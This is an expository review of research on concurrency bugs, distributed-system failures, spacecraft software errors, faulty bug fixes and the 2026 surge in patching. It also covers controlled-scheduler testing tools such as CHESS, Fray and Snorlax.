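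Of the 74 non-deadlock bugs, 72 (97 per cent) were atomicity violations, order violations or both. One of the two exceptions was the MySQL watchdog that crashed a busy server. Two-thirds of the 74 involved a single variable. Although the servers run hundreds of threads, 101 of the 105 bugs (96 per cent) needed no more than two threads to trigger them. Seven of the deadlocks needed only one thread, which waited for a resource it already held.

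The most important finding for testers is that, in 92 per cent of the bugs, a particular order of at most four memory accesses or lock operations guaranteed the failure. If two threads take 50 steps each, there are 3.9 million ways to choose four of the 100 steps. Each thread's own steps stay in sequence, so a group of four can occur in at most six orders. That makes about 17 million cases, compared with 10<sup>29</sup> ways to interleave all 100 steps. Covering those cases would take far fewer than 17 million runs, because every run puts all 3.9 million groups into some order. Doubling the length of both threads multiplies the number of cases by only about 16, but raises the number of interleavings from 10<sup>29</sup> to about 10<sup>59</sup>.

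Besides the right input, a tester needs some control over the scheduler to force a particular order, and ordinary tests lack it.

### Why a simple trigger can still be rare

Without that control, a failure that needs only two threads may still require one of them to act within a very short window. Suppose a thread checks a variable and uses it 50 nanoseconds later, and does this 100 times a second. A second thread, on another processor, changes the variable once a second at an unrelated moment. The windows add up to 5 microseconds in every second, so each change has a 1 in 200,000 chance of falling in one, and the program fails about once in 2.3 days. Ten times the load means ten times as many windows and ten times as many changes, so the program fails a hundred times as often, about every 33 minutes, though each failure still involves only two threads. Lu and colleagues use this reasoning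 to reconcile their result with the common experience that concurrency bugs appear under heavy load.

The bug reports show how hard it is for programmers to reproduce and diagnose rare failures. One Mozilla developer worked on the program all day but met a certain bug only once a day. Another person had seen a bug only once, on one machine, and suspected that the machine's two processors had something to do with it. In a third case, the programmers closed the report because they could not repeat the failure, and they fixed the bug only after somebody found a reliable way to cause it. The reports for 29 of the 57 Mozilla bugs did not mention any help from a diagnostic tool, a memory dump or a stack trace, and many programmers seem to have found the cause just by reading the code.

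### What transactional memory might have prevented

Lu and colleagues also asked how many of the bugs a better programming language could have prevented. They considered transactional memory, which lets a programmer mark a block of code as a transaction. If another thread interferes with the block, the system undoes the partial work and runs the block again, so the whole block appears to run at once.

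The researchers judged that transactional memory could have helped avoid 41 of the 105 bugs, or 39 per cent. It might have helped with another 44 if its designers could overcome certain obstacles. In 30 of those, the block of code contained something the system cannot easily undo, such as writing to a file. One example is the MySQL thread that checks a piece of text and then prints it. In most of the others, the block was too long. Transactional memory would have helped little with the remaining 20 bugs because, like a lock, it does not determine which of two events comes first.

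These figures come from reading bug reports, not from rewriting the four programs with transactions and counting the bugs that remained. Transactions also require the programmer to mark the right block of code, and many atomicity violations exist because someone didn't notice that the steps belonged together. Even so, the estimate supports the case for design, since a single language feature might have avoided more than a third of a sample of real concurrency bugs without relying on a tester happening to trigger them.

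### Failures in distributed data systems

Lu and colleagues looked only for concurrency bugs, so their work cannot show what share of all failures such bugs cause. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) selected failures regardless of cause. They drew 198 at random from the bug trackers of five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They used only reports from 2010 or later with one of the top priority labels, and tried to exclude failures that developers had found in their own test systems. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a classification, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

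| What the failure depended on | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right events in the right order, whatever their exact timing | 147 | 74% |
| An outside event coming before or after a particular internal step | 27 | 14% |
| An atomicity violation between threads | 13 | 7% |
| Lock contention | 4 | 2% |
| A deadlock between threads | 3 | 2% |
| Other unpredictable behaviour, for example in the operating system | 4 | 2% |

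Three-quarters of the 198 failures were deterministic, and only 20, or 10 per cent, came from the way threads interleaved or competed for locks. 98 per cent of the failures could occur with no more than three machines, even though the systems often run on thousands. The researchers judged that a unit test could reproduce 77 per cent of the failures. These include many that depended on the timing of an outside event, because a test can simulate the event and call the internal steps in the required order.

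A failure can be deterministic and still be hard to anticipate. In one HDFS case, a user stores a block of data while only one storage machine is running. The system labels the block version 100 and queues it for copying. The user then adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the queue entry still has the number 100. When a second machine starts, the system tries to copy version 100 to it from the first. The first machine no longer has that version, so the copy fails and the data stays on one machine, where a single breakdown could destroy it. All three events are routine, but a tester has to try all three in that order to trigger the failure. Of the failures studied, 77 per cent required more than one event, and the order mattered in 88 per cent of those.

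In 44 (92 per cent) of the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. One MapReduce error handler contained little more than a note reminding the programmer to write it, and when the error occurred, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines. An HDFS handler was meant to shut down a machine that had the wrong software version, but it caught every other kind of error as well, so a glitch in the central server brought down every storage machine.

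In 17 of the 48 catastrophic failures, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake without knowing the system, because the error handler ignored the error, shut everything down for too many kinds of error, or was visibly unfinished. In another 11, any test that executed the handler would have exposed the fault. Simple checks could therefore have revealed the faults behind 28 of the failures, or 58 per cent.

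Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for the mistakes a reviewer could spot. One error handler in the cloud software CloudStack, for example, contained only a comment. In nine widely used systems, Aspirator found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, along with 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of these findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143.

This is the best evidence from bug records against the view that testing is hopeless for complex systems. It is limited, though, because a unit test is easy to write once somebody knows the cause. The developers of these systems had already used unit tests, random error injection and automatic bug finders, and more of the same would probably have missed most of these failures too. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working back to a test that reaches it. This is practical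 for HDFS, which had 2,652 handlers, whereas there are far too many possible sequences of events to try them all.

The 92 per cent figure may also be specific to these systems. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which faulty error recovery caused 36 per cent of the high-impact failures. Yuan and colleagues' sample also cannot show how often handlers work, because errors they dealt with correctly never became failures.

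The result favours testing over design less clearly than the paper's title suggests, because error handlers are themselves a design feature, meant to stop small faults from spreading. In at least 11 of the catastrophic failures, apparently nobody had ever tested the handler. Amazon's outage had a similar weakness in the code that should have restored the DNS record.

### Frequency and fixing time

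MySQL's bug tracker gives a rough idea of how common concurrency bugs are among all bugs. For *A Study of the Internal and External Effects of Concurrency Bugs* (2010), Fonseca, Li and colleagues ran a keyword search on about 12,500 closed reports on the MySQL server and got 583 matches. They sampled 347 of these and found 80 concurrency bugs that they could analyse. If the other 236 matches contained the same proportion, the tracker held about 134 such bugs, or roughly 1 per cent of the closed reports. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed reports without the keywords and the researchers dropped reports with too little detail.

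The difference from Yuan and colleagues' 10 per cent may mean that timing faults are more common among serious failures than among bugs in general, since their sample contained only high-priority failures and the MySQL tracker includes minor bugs. But the programs were different too, so the comparison is only suggestive. The proportion of concurrency bugs in MySQL more than doubled over six years. Fonseca and colleagues could not tell whether multicore machines were exposing more old bugs or programmers were adding new ones as they made the code more parallel.

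About 15 per cent of the 80 concurrency bugs studied were hard to trace because they silently corrupted the program's internal data. Users saw a failure only later, if at all, after the interleaving that caused it was over. Nearly all of these bugs made the database return wrong answers, which are harder to detect than a crash. They were slightly more severe than the other concurrency bugs but, surprisingly, easier to fix.

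The programmers typically took many months to close each concurrency bug, and some bugs took more than a year. The delay is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a report may also wait because nobody considers it urgent. The sample probably understates the delay too, because it includes only closed reports. A bug reported in 2009 could appear only if the programmers fixed it within months.

### Conditions that nobody specified

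Leveson and Turner believed that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. Records from spacecraft give some support to this. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a 1993 study in which Robyn Lutz examined 87 software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. About half involved functions that existed but behaved wrongly. The others included wrong values for a limit, faulty interaction with other components, and missing operations, such as a check that input was reasonable.

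Lutz then traced each error to a human mistake and to a weakness in the development process. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The other faults came mainly from failures to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, the requirement was missing. Errors without safety consequences more often originated in the design phase.

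Integration and system testing found all 209 errors. Testers can therefore sometimes notice a missing requirement once the software runs with the hardware that its developers had misunderstood. Lutz was concerned that such tests come late, so she mostly recommended earlier work, such as studying interfaces, using formal specifications and requiring the software to cope with invalid input.

Some problems get past testing and appear only in operation. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), classified 199 critical anomalies that seven spacecraft had after launch. Unusual situations triggered a third of them: a hardware failure, recovery from an earlier fault, or a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument. Only 18 per cent happened during a critical phase such as launch or landing. Some anomalies had several triggers, each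 harmless by itself.

The most frequent remedy, in 31 per cent of the cases, was a change to procedures or documentation. Engineers changed the flight software in 44 cases. In about a third of those, they added a requirement to handle a rare but dangerous event or make up for failing hardware, and the rest were split evenly between design and coding fixes. A sensor that wears out after years in space, for example, can create a need that did not exist at launch. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of such systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, so it is a mistake to confine this work to the start of a project.

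*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study by Prokop, found a similar pattern over a much longer period. It classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. Only ten incidents (18 per cent) were programming errors in the traditional sense, including the Therac-25 and the 2003 blackout alarm. Additional code could have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents, including one in which F-22 fighters' computers crashed when the planes crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the fault.

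Prokop also judged that 16 per cent of the incidents arose from things that nobody could reasonably have known beforehand. That share depends heavily on who is judging. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the software responded to faulty sensor data, even though designers can expect sensors to fail. Hindsight also inflates the 40 per cent figure, because almost any failure suggests some extra check once its cause is known.

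Gray and Prokop report very different figures for how often a retry or restart clears a failure, and much of the difference comes from how they collected cases. Gray found that 131 of 132 software faults did not recur when a backup retried the work, while Prokop thought that a reboot would have cleared only 4 of the 55 incidents. Gray's log held only faults that the program's own checks had caught, whereas in 85 per cent of Prokop's incidents the software kept running and produced wrong output. People also rarely record a failure as an incident if a restart fixes it in seconds.

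### Bugs that are missing from the records

The same difficulty affects the bug trackers. Lu and colleagues could include a bug only if somebody had noticed the failure, reported it, recognised that timing was involved, found the cause and repaired it. A user who sees a crash once and cannot repeat it may not report it. If programmers mistake a race for a hardware glitch, their report may contain none of the search keywords. Fonseca and colleagues left out reports marked "can't repeat" because these seldom contain a repair or a detailed discussion, but that label probably fits many of the hardest timing faults.

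Suppose a program has 100 concurrency bugs with simple triggers and 100 with complicated ones, and programmers diagnose 80 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Simple triggers would then account for 89 per cent of the recorded bugs but only half of all the bugs. Lu's 92 per cent likewise covers only bugs that programmers managed to fix. Nobody knows the true diagnosis rates, so the share among all bugs may be much lower.

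Lu and colleagues reply that unreported and unfixed bugs are probably less important than those in their sample. This is plausible for most bugs, since people put more effort into reporting and fixing those that trouble many users. It is less convincing for rare failures with large consequences. The race in FirstEnergy's alarm system, for example, could not have been in any bug record before the blackout.

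The spacecraft reports that Lutz and Mikulski used are less selective. Operators file one whenever a system behaves differently from what they expected, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The 199 anomalies therefore include 27 that led to no fix, and in eight of those the software had worked correctly but the operator had expected the wrong behavior. Bug studies that include only repaired faults would have excluded all 27.

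Yuan and colleagues' sample probably overstates the share of deterministic failures, since these are easier to reproduce and therefore to resolve. But the bias would have to be large for deterministic failures to be a minority. The trackers would have to be missing at least 96 non-deterministic failures for every 198 failures in the sample, or nearly two for each non-deterministic failure that developers resolved. Whatever records are missing, simple checks could have exposed the faults behind 28 catastrophic failures in systems that people relied on.

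## How often repairs fail or add new faults

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled repairs to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, all for bugs found after release. They found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of these repairs were incorrect. Concurrency bugs were the hardest of the common types to repair, with 39 per cent of repairs incorrect.

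These figures count only repairs that proved faulty in the field and affected users. The true shares are probably higher, since a faulty repair that nobody noticed would have been counted as correct. The undercount may be largest for concurrency bugs, because a bad repair can leave a fault that appears only once in several months. According to the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), which summarises the study, almost half of the faulty repairs could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. The post attributes the mistakes to tight deadlines and to programmers and testers focusing too narrowly on the reported symptom.

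Programmers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27 per cent of the incorrect repairs. Yin and colleagues concluded that programmers and reviewers often knew too little about the code. But the figure alone can't show that unfamiliarity made a difference, because newcomers could also have written 27 per cent of the correct repairs. Yin (2012), in *Characterizing system failures in commercial and open source systems*, a thesis covering the same study, says only that inadequate knowledge may increase the chance of an incorrect fix.

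### How a repair goes wrong

Lu and colleagues traced earlier attempts to repair the 57 Mozilla bugs in their study, choosing Mozilla because it kept the best record of its patches (submitted code changes). For 17 of the bugs (30 per cent), programmers had submitted at least one faulty patch before the correct one. Of the 23 faulty patches, twelve added an ordinary bug, five added a concurrency bug, and six made the original failure rarer without removing it.

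One of those six concerned a shared list that Thread B could free while Thread A still needed it. The programmers added a flag. Thread B set the flag before freeing the list, and Thread A checked it first and skipped its work if the flag was set. That left one bad order:

1. Thread A checks the flag and finds it clear.
2. Thread B sets the flag and frees the list.
3. Thread A uses the freed list, and the program crashes.

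The programmers finally added a second flag. Thread A raises it before checking the first flag and lowers it when it has finished with the list. Thread B now waits for Thread A to lower it before freeing anything. Under a weak memory model, even this fix needs extra synchronisation, because each thread could otherwise miss the other's flag.

A patch that only shortens the dangerous window can easily pass a test. The program in the earlier example fails about once in 2.3 days because of a 50-nanosecond window. If a patch cuts the window to 5 nanoseconds, the program will still fail about once in 23 days. A week of testing would show about three failures before the patch, but after it there is a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. A thousand customers running the patched program continuously would have about 43 failures a day between them.

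Adding a lock can turn a race into a deadlock, as the example of the object and its listeners showed, and removing a lock can turn a deadlock into a race. In 19 of the 31 deadlocks that Lu and colleagues studied, programmers fixed the problem by stopping one thread from taking one of the locks or other resources. This breaks the circular wait but may leave shared data unprotected. Some of the programmers wrote in the bug reports that they knew their fix would introduce a new concurrency bug, but accepted it because they thought it was unlikely to occur.

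A repair can also use a lock that protects nothing. *VeriFix* (2025) describes one in which the code locked a field that was different for every object, so threads working on different objects took different locks and never waited for each other. Nobody discovered the mistake for two years. Programmers typically test a repair with the input that exposed the original bug, but not with other inputs or thread schedules. *VeriFix* also reports that nearly 70 per cent of first repairs are faulty. That is hard to reconcile with the Mozilla record, where 70 per cent of the bugs had no faulty patch.

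Programmers sometimes cannot test a repair because they cannot reproduce the original failure. In one Mozilla case, they gave up trying to reproduce it and submitted a patch based on a guess that turned out to be wrong.

The repairs that eventually worked were often small design changes. Programmers added or changed locks for only 20 of the 74 non-deadlock bugs, and for another 19 they changed a data structure or an algorithm. In one MySQL bug, threads were overwriting a variable they didn't need to share, so the programmers gave each thread its own copy. This removed every race on that variable, including any that nobody had reported. Lu and colleagues did not compare how often each kind of repair failed, so their data cannot show that redesign is safer than adding a lock.

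### Why the counts differ

Later studies of Linux give lower figures. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 6,946 fixed bugs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google's automatic testing system, syzbot, had reported the bugs. At least 4.1 per cent of the fixes corrected another fix in the same collection, and at least 2.1 per cent later needed correcting themselves. These figures are minimums because the method misses any correction outside the collection. One networking fix, for example, kept an object in memory while the code was using it, but overlooked a state in which the object did not exist. Wu, a researcher at Northwestern University, estimates that about 6 per cent of all Linux kernel patches are incorrect. That estimate covers more than repairs of bugs that users had met.

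The rate is lower still in records of security flaws. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) found 25,113 publicly recorded vulnerabilities with open-source patches, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. In 641 cases an earlier patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a bug. These are at most 3 per cent of all the vulnerabilities. But a correction often gets its own database entry, which this method would not link to the original repair. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 26 incomplete Linux fixes, each with two separate entries.

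Counting patches can also exaggerate how often repairs fail. In 830 of Qi and colleagues' cases, programmers had made separate patches for different versions or projects. *Understanding Concurrency Vulnerabilities in Linux Kernel* (2022) reports that only 19 of 101 concurrency vulnerabilities needed a single patch and that 37 needed more than five, and attributes this to trial and error. But some of those patches may have been parts or copies of one correct repair.

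Liu and colleagues' cases show how a timing fault can mislead a programmer. One Linux crash came from a null pointer. The first repair dealt with the pointer, but the underlying problem was missing synchronisation, which a later repair fixed by adding a lock. Most of the 26 faulty fixes went unnoticed for 50 to 200 days, and one for more than four years.

Programmers are more likely to have to work from a fault's symptoms when they cannot reproduce it. In Bai and colleagues' collection, 44.7 per cent of concurrency bugs had no reproducer (a small program that triggers the failure), compared with 22.4 per cent of other bugs. The lack of reproducers is one plausible reason why 39 per cent of the concurrency bug fixes in Yin and colleagues' study were incorrect, although neither study tested this explanation.

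### Repair can work even when many repairs fail

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and 39 per cent of repairs leave one fault behind, either the original or a new one. The first 100 repairs leave 39 faults, the next 39 leave about 15, and the programmers need about 164 repairs to remove them all. In general they need N/(1 − r) repairs, where N is the number of faults at the start and r is the average number of faults that each repair leaves. The total is finite only if r is below 1. Mozilla's programmers needed 80 patches for 57 bugs, which gives an r of 0.29.

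This calculation assumes that somebody notices every faulty repair. If a repair leaves a fault that appears once in ten years, the programmers will probably count the repair as a success. It also treats all faults as equal, even though one new fault may do more harm than the ten the programmers removed.

### When a correct diagnosis does not justify a fix

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet troubled them. The IBM data that Littlewood and Strigini used were his, and in them about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. IBM could learn of such faults because so many customers ran the same software that one of them would eventually run into each fault.

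Adams modelled failures as random events, with a different rate for each fault, and estimated how many failures a customer would avoid by installing a fix before encountering the fault. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of faults that caused frequent failures, which customers found early in a product's life. For most faults found after a product had accumulated hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer should install a fix only after encountering the problem.

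His reason was that fixes can introduce faults. Suppose, as an invented example, that one fix in a hundred adds a fault that stops the customer's system once a year. Each fix then causes 0.01 failures a year on average. A fix for a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents only 0.0002 failures a year, so on average it causes 50 times as many failures as it prevents. If the original fault causes a failure every five years, the fix prevents 0.2 failures a year and is well worth installing. The two risks are equal for a fault that causes a failure once a century.

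A supplier with 5,000 customers can expect about one failure a year from a fault that each customer would meet once in 5,000 years. It may therefore make sense for the supplier to correct the fault in the next version, after thorough testing, even though no single customer should hurry to install a separate fix.

### Does maintenance make programs worse?

In the 1970s, László Belady and Meir Lehman studied successive releases of OS/360, a large IBM operating system. The number of modules grew steadily, but the number that programmers had to change for each release grew much faster. Belady and Lehman concluded that a maintained program becomes more disordered unless somebody works to reduce the disorder. Lehman (1980) wrote that repairing a worn machine restores it to an earlier state, whereas software does not wear out, and repairing it moves it away from the earlier implementation.

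If disorder makes repairs harder, it should also make them fail more often. Capers Jones, a software consultant quoted in the blog post on incorrect fixes, estimated that about 7 per cent of repairs add a new defect, but that the share had exceeded 20 per cent in very complex and poorly structured applications. This supports the case for good design, because a clear structure would make later repairs less likely to add defects. However, Jones's figures don't separate the effect of poor structure from that of complexity, which sometimes comes from the task itself.

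OS/360's history is also weak evidence about repair in particular, because its programmers were adding functions as well as fixing bugs. The law is also hard to refute, because it makes an exception when people work to reduce disorder. If a program stays orderly for twenty years, a defender can say that somebody must have done that work.

Gu, Jin and colleagues, in *What Change History Tells Us about Thread Synchronization*, looked at locks in more than 250,000 revisions of Apache, Mozilla, MySQL and the media player MPlayer. Programmers had written 20 to 25 per cent of the lock-protected stretches of code before adding the lock. In many cases they had forgotten the lock, and in others a later change had made the data shared. Programmers later adjusted the synchronisation of more than a quarter of these stretches. One 668-line stretch in MySQL changed 39 times in six years. The number of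 such changes stayed about level as the programs aged, and any one stretch changed less often as it got older, so the changes only resemble the disorder that Belady and Lehman described.

The main objection to the pessimistic view is that widely used software has often become more reliable through repair. The program in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, for example, failed far less often after six of its bugs were fixed, and Gray assumed years of successful debugging when he explained his Tandem records. Liu and colleagues found that incomplete security fixes in Linux had generally declined since 2010, although 26 cases are too few to establish a trend. Programs that got worse with every repair are probably missing from this evidence, because customers stopped using them. Belady and Lehman could also be right about a program that is becoming more reliable, since it can fail less often while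 becoming harder to change.

### The patches of 2026

In 2026 AI tools began to find vulnerabilities much faster, and software makers shipped far more fixes. Microsoft's November release covered 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 in November 2025, according to an opinion column in the Observer. The October release fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. VulnCheck, a security research firm, counted more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the previous year's total. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

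At the lowest error rate that Yin and colleagues found, 14.8 per cent, Microsoft's November release would have contained about 183 wrong fixes, compared with nine a year earlier. That rate comes from other software and is fifteen years old, so the calculation only shows how quickly the problem grows with the number of fixes. The rate could also rise if the same people have to write and test twenty times as many fixes. Better tools for finding bugs have not sped up repair. Bai and colleagues found that the median time from a kernel bug's first crash to its fix had stayed at about three weeks since 2019. AI agents can write patches, but somebody still has to check them.

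In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other organisations within days of each other. Officials, companies and commentators disagreed about how much patching was to blame. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said in a White House statement that institutions were patching vulnerabilities and upgrading old systems, and that some systems were not coming back as expected. He said a software patch caused the NSA's classified network to fail on 17 November. The magazine Entrepreneur, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that a system upgrade had gone wrong in most of the cases. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, said that patches change code and sometimes have unexpected results.

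The organisations' own accounts give less support to the idea of a common cause. The Transportation Department said that a router flooded the air traffic control network after a contractor installed it while replacing copper lines with fibre. Microsoft's outage did begin with a faulty repair, made to its gateway servers in July, but the published explanations do not describe the repair as a security patch or connect it with AI. The Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives and claims no inside knowledge, thinks that pressure on overworked staff contributed to some of the outages.

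Clayton's explanation is therefore most credible for the NSA, where he named a patch as the cause. A cluster of outages within a few days is weak evidence of a general trend, because large organisations also have outages in ordinary months. A better test would compare outages per thousand updates before and after the rise in patching, but the published accounts do not include these figures.

Delaying fixes is also risky. The column notes that attackers may begin to exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Adams's advice to wait does not apply to these flaws, because he assumed that failures occur at random. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause a failure on the first day if an attacker creates the right conditions.

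A hurried, incomplete fix can also help an attacker. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux patch that rejected any count above a maximum, but stored the count in a form that could turn a very large number into a negative one, which passed the check. Programmers corrected the mistake 18 days later. In the meantime, anyone who read the public patch could see which code to examine.

The columnist recommends setting different patching deadlines for different systems, such as a payments platform and an internal reporting tool. A company could then quickly patch systems that attackers can reach, and follow Adams's advice for rare faults that nobody could exploit.

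## Experiments on finding and reproducing concurrency bugs

A programmer who can reproduce a timing failure at will can find its cause and check that a repair works. Ordinary tests rarely allow this, but researchers have built tools that take over thread scheduling from the operating system. Some of the newest use AI agents to choose which interleavings to try. Experiments with these tools help show whether testing in general misses timing faults, or only the common practice of running the same test many times.

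### CHESS

Musuvathi and colleagues built CHESS at Microsoft to control the scheduling of existing programs. It adds a thin layer of code between a program and the system functions that start threads, take locks or send signals. Whenever a thread calls one of these functions, CHESS decides which thread runs next, and it lets only one run at a time. A test then goes through three stages:

1. CHESS runs the test and lets each thread continue until it finishes, has to wait or gives up the processor. It records every choice it makes and the alternatives it had.
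2. It repeats the test with different choices, starting with schedules that need few preemptions.
3. If a run fails, CHESS saves the list of choices, and following the same list repeats the failure.

One early user of CHESS had written a library for concurrent programs, and a nightly test of it hung after passing for many months. Under CHESS the same test deadlocked after 6,737 interleavings, which took just over 20 seconds. The researchers could then replay the deadlock and step through it in a debugger without the probe effect, because CHESS, rather than timing, determined the order of events. One thread had been cancelling a group of tasks while another was collecting them, and the code failed to mark that a cancellation was in progress.

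CHESS found 27 bugs in eight programs, the largest of which was Singularity, a research operating system of about 175,000 lines. Twenty-five of the bugs were previously unknown, and 21 of those had never caused a failure in many months of stress tests, which run a program repeatedly under heavy load. The other four had caused occasional failures that nobody could explain, which CHESS reproduced with fewer than ten threads and two preemptions.

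For most of the programs, the researchers and testers adapted existing stress tests, so the improvement came mainly from controlling the schedule rather than from new test scenarios. This is strong evidence that months of clean stress tests are a poor guide to what a better test would find. The experiment can't show how many bugs CHESS missed, because nobody knew how many the programs contained.

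To use CHESS, testers had to reduce the number of threads in their tests and remove the random pauses that earlier testers had added to vary the timing. They also had to make every run start from the same state, because otherwise a saved list of choices might not fit the next run. To save time, CHESS did not interrupt threads inside libraries that the researchers assumed were safe, so it could miss bugs there.

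### Measuring a randomised scheduler

Burckhardt and colleagues tested their random-priority scheduler on six programs with known bugs to compare its actual chance of finding each bug with the guaranteed minimum. They ran each program a million times under their scheduler and a million times under a stress test that they had tried to make as effective as possible. They also tried inserting random delays where threads communicate.

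| Program | Stress test | Random delays | Random priorities | Guaranteed minimum for random priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFT (scientific calculation) | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| LU (scientific calculation) | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes (scientific simulation) | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
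| Dryad (distributed computing) | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

The stress test never triggered three of the six bugs. By the rule of three, a million clean runs of PBZIP2 would put its failure rate below about three in a million. That bound applies only to the timings the stress test produced. Under a different scheduler, PBZIP2 failed in 70 per cent of runs.

The measured chance of finding a bug was often far higher than the guaranteed chance. In the work-stealing queue, adding threads made the bug easier to find because it had more opportunities to occur, although the guaranteed chance falls as the number of threads rises. In Barnes, the measured chance was slightly below the guarantee because the implemented scheduler sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that is making no progress, which the theorem does not account for.

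The scheduler also found one previously unknown bug each in Firefox and Internet Explorer, and slowed programs down by a factor of two or three. Burckhardt and colleagues report that it found the queue's bug on the 6th run and Dryad's on the 35th, while CHESS needed about 200 runs and about 1,000 runs respectively. These figures fit poorly with the table. At 0.2 per cent a run, the chance of finding the queue's bug within six runs is about 1 per cent, and at 16 per cent a run, needing 35 runs to find Dryad's would be very unusual. The comparisons probably used different settings from the table, and single results are also weak evidence.

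### Simple random scheduling does surprisingly well

In *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts (2015) made a broader comparison of five methods, none of which they had invented. They collected 49 programs with known bugs and generally allowed each method 100,000 schedules per program.

| Method | Programs in which it found the bug |
| --- | --- |
| Random priorities, set for depth 3 | 48 |
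| Delay bounding, which limits departures from a fixed scheduling rule | 45 |
| Choosing a thread at random at every step | 43 |
| Preemption bounding, the strategy CHESS uses | 38 |
| Trying schedules one after another without a limit | 33 |

Thomson and colleagues included random scheduling only as a baseline, on a reviewer's suggestion, and expected it to do badly. It found bugs in more programs than preemption bounding did, and in only two fewer than delay bounding. In 18 of the 49 programs, it exposed the bug in at least half of its runs. Random scheduling has almost no chance of causing the earlier failure that needs 52 uninterrupted steps, so most of the benchmark's bugs were evidently much easier to trigger.

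Thomson and colleagues concluded that preemption bounding helps less than its supporters thought, that the programs commonly used to evaluate such tools do not represent real bugs, or both. The random method still differs from simply running a program repeatedly, because it controls every switch between threads and can replay any failure. Preemption bounding, unlike random choice, can rule out some bugs. If a tool has tried every schedule with at most two preemptions and found nothing, any bug that remains for that input needs at least three.

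The comparison left out eight other programs because they used features that most of the tools could not control, such as network communication, several processes or signals from the operating system. Those features are common in large services, so the results are least informative about the kind of software that failed at Amazon and Microsoft. *SysPro* (2026) addresses one of the excluded cases, races between separate processes, by using the original bug report to work out what to run and when to interfere. It reproduced 18 of 19 such bugs, whereas running the same processes together at random for two hours each reproduced none.

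### Reaching ordinary software

*Fray* reports that most Java programmers still test concurrent code by running the same test in a loop. Better methods had existed for over twenty years, but the tools were hard to apply. Some replaced Java's locks with imitations that stopped working when Java changed, and one system presented in 2024 supported only versions of Java superseded in 2017. The Fray tool keeps the program's own locks and adds a second set that controls which thread may proceed.

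The researchers ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects: the messaging system Kafka, the search library Lucene and Google's Guava library. It found 18 bugs, which could make 371 of the tests fail under certain interleavings. Developers have confirmed 16 of the bugs and fixed 12. Some were failures the developers already knew about but had been unable to reproduce.

About one in seven of these tests could therefore fail on code that its developers had tested for years. Fray switches threads only where they synchronise. This is enough to cover every behaviour of a program if it has no data races and nothing else varies between runs, but not if the program depends on the clock or the network. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft use controlled schedulers on large programs, but that researchers have hardly evaluated these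 schedulers on operating system kernels, where timing faults matter a great deal.

### Recording a failure when it happens

Controlled schedulers search for failures before release, while record and replay lets programmers study a failure that has already happened. As the program runs, a recorder saves its inputs, the results of its system calls and the order in which its threads ran. A programmer can later feed this record back to the program and reproduce the failure as often as necessary.

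Recording the order slows a program considerably when its threads run on several processors at once. Kasikci, Cui and colleagues (2017) note in *Lazy Diagnosis of In-Production Concurrency Bugs* that even the best general recorders could triple a program's running time. Mozilla's recorder, rr, avoids most of this problem by running one thread at a time, but this changes the program's timing, and that probe effect can hide a bug that appears only when threads run in parallel.

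Kasikci and colleagues asked how precisely a recorder needs to measure time. They reproduced 54 known bugs in 13 systems and timed the events that led to each failure. The shortest gap between two such events was 91 microseconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as the nanosecond resolution that detailed recorders are designed for. Their tool, Snorlax, therefore uses the coarse record that modern processors can keep of the instructions they execute, and analyses the program's code afterwards to identify the likely causes of the failure. It slowed programs by about 1 per cent on average and could diagnose a bug after a single failure.

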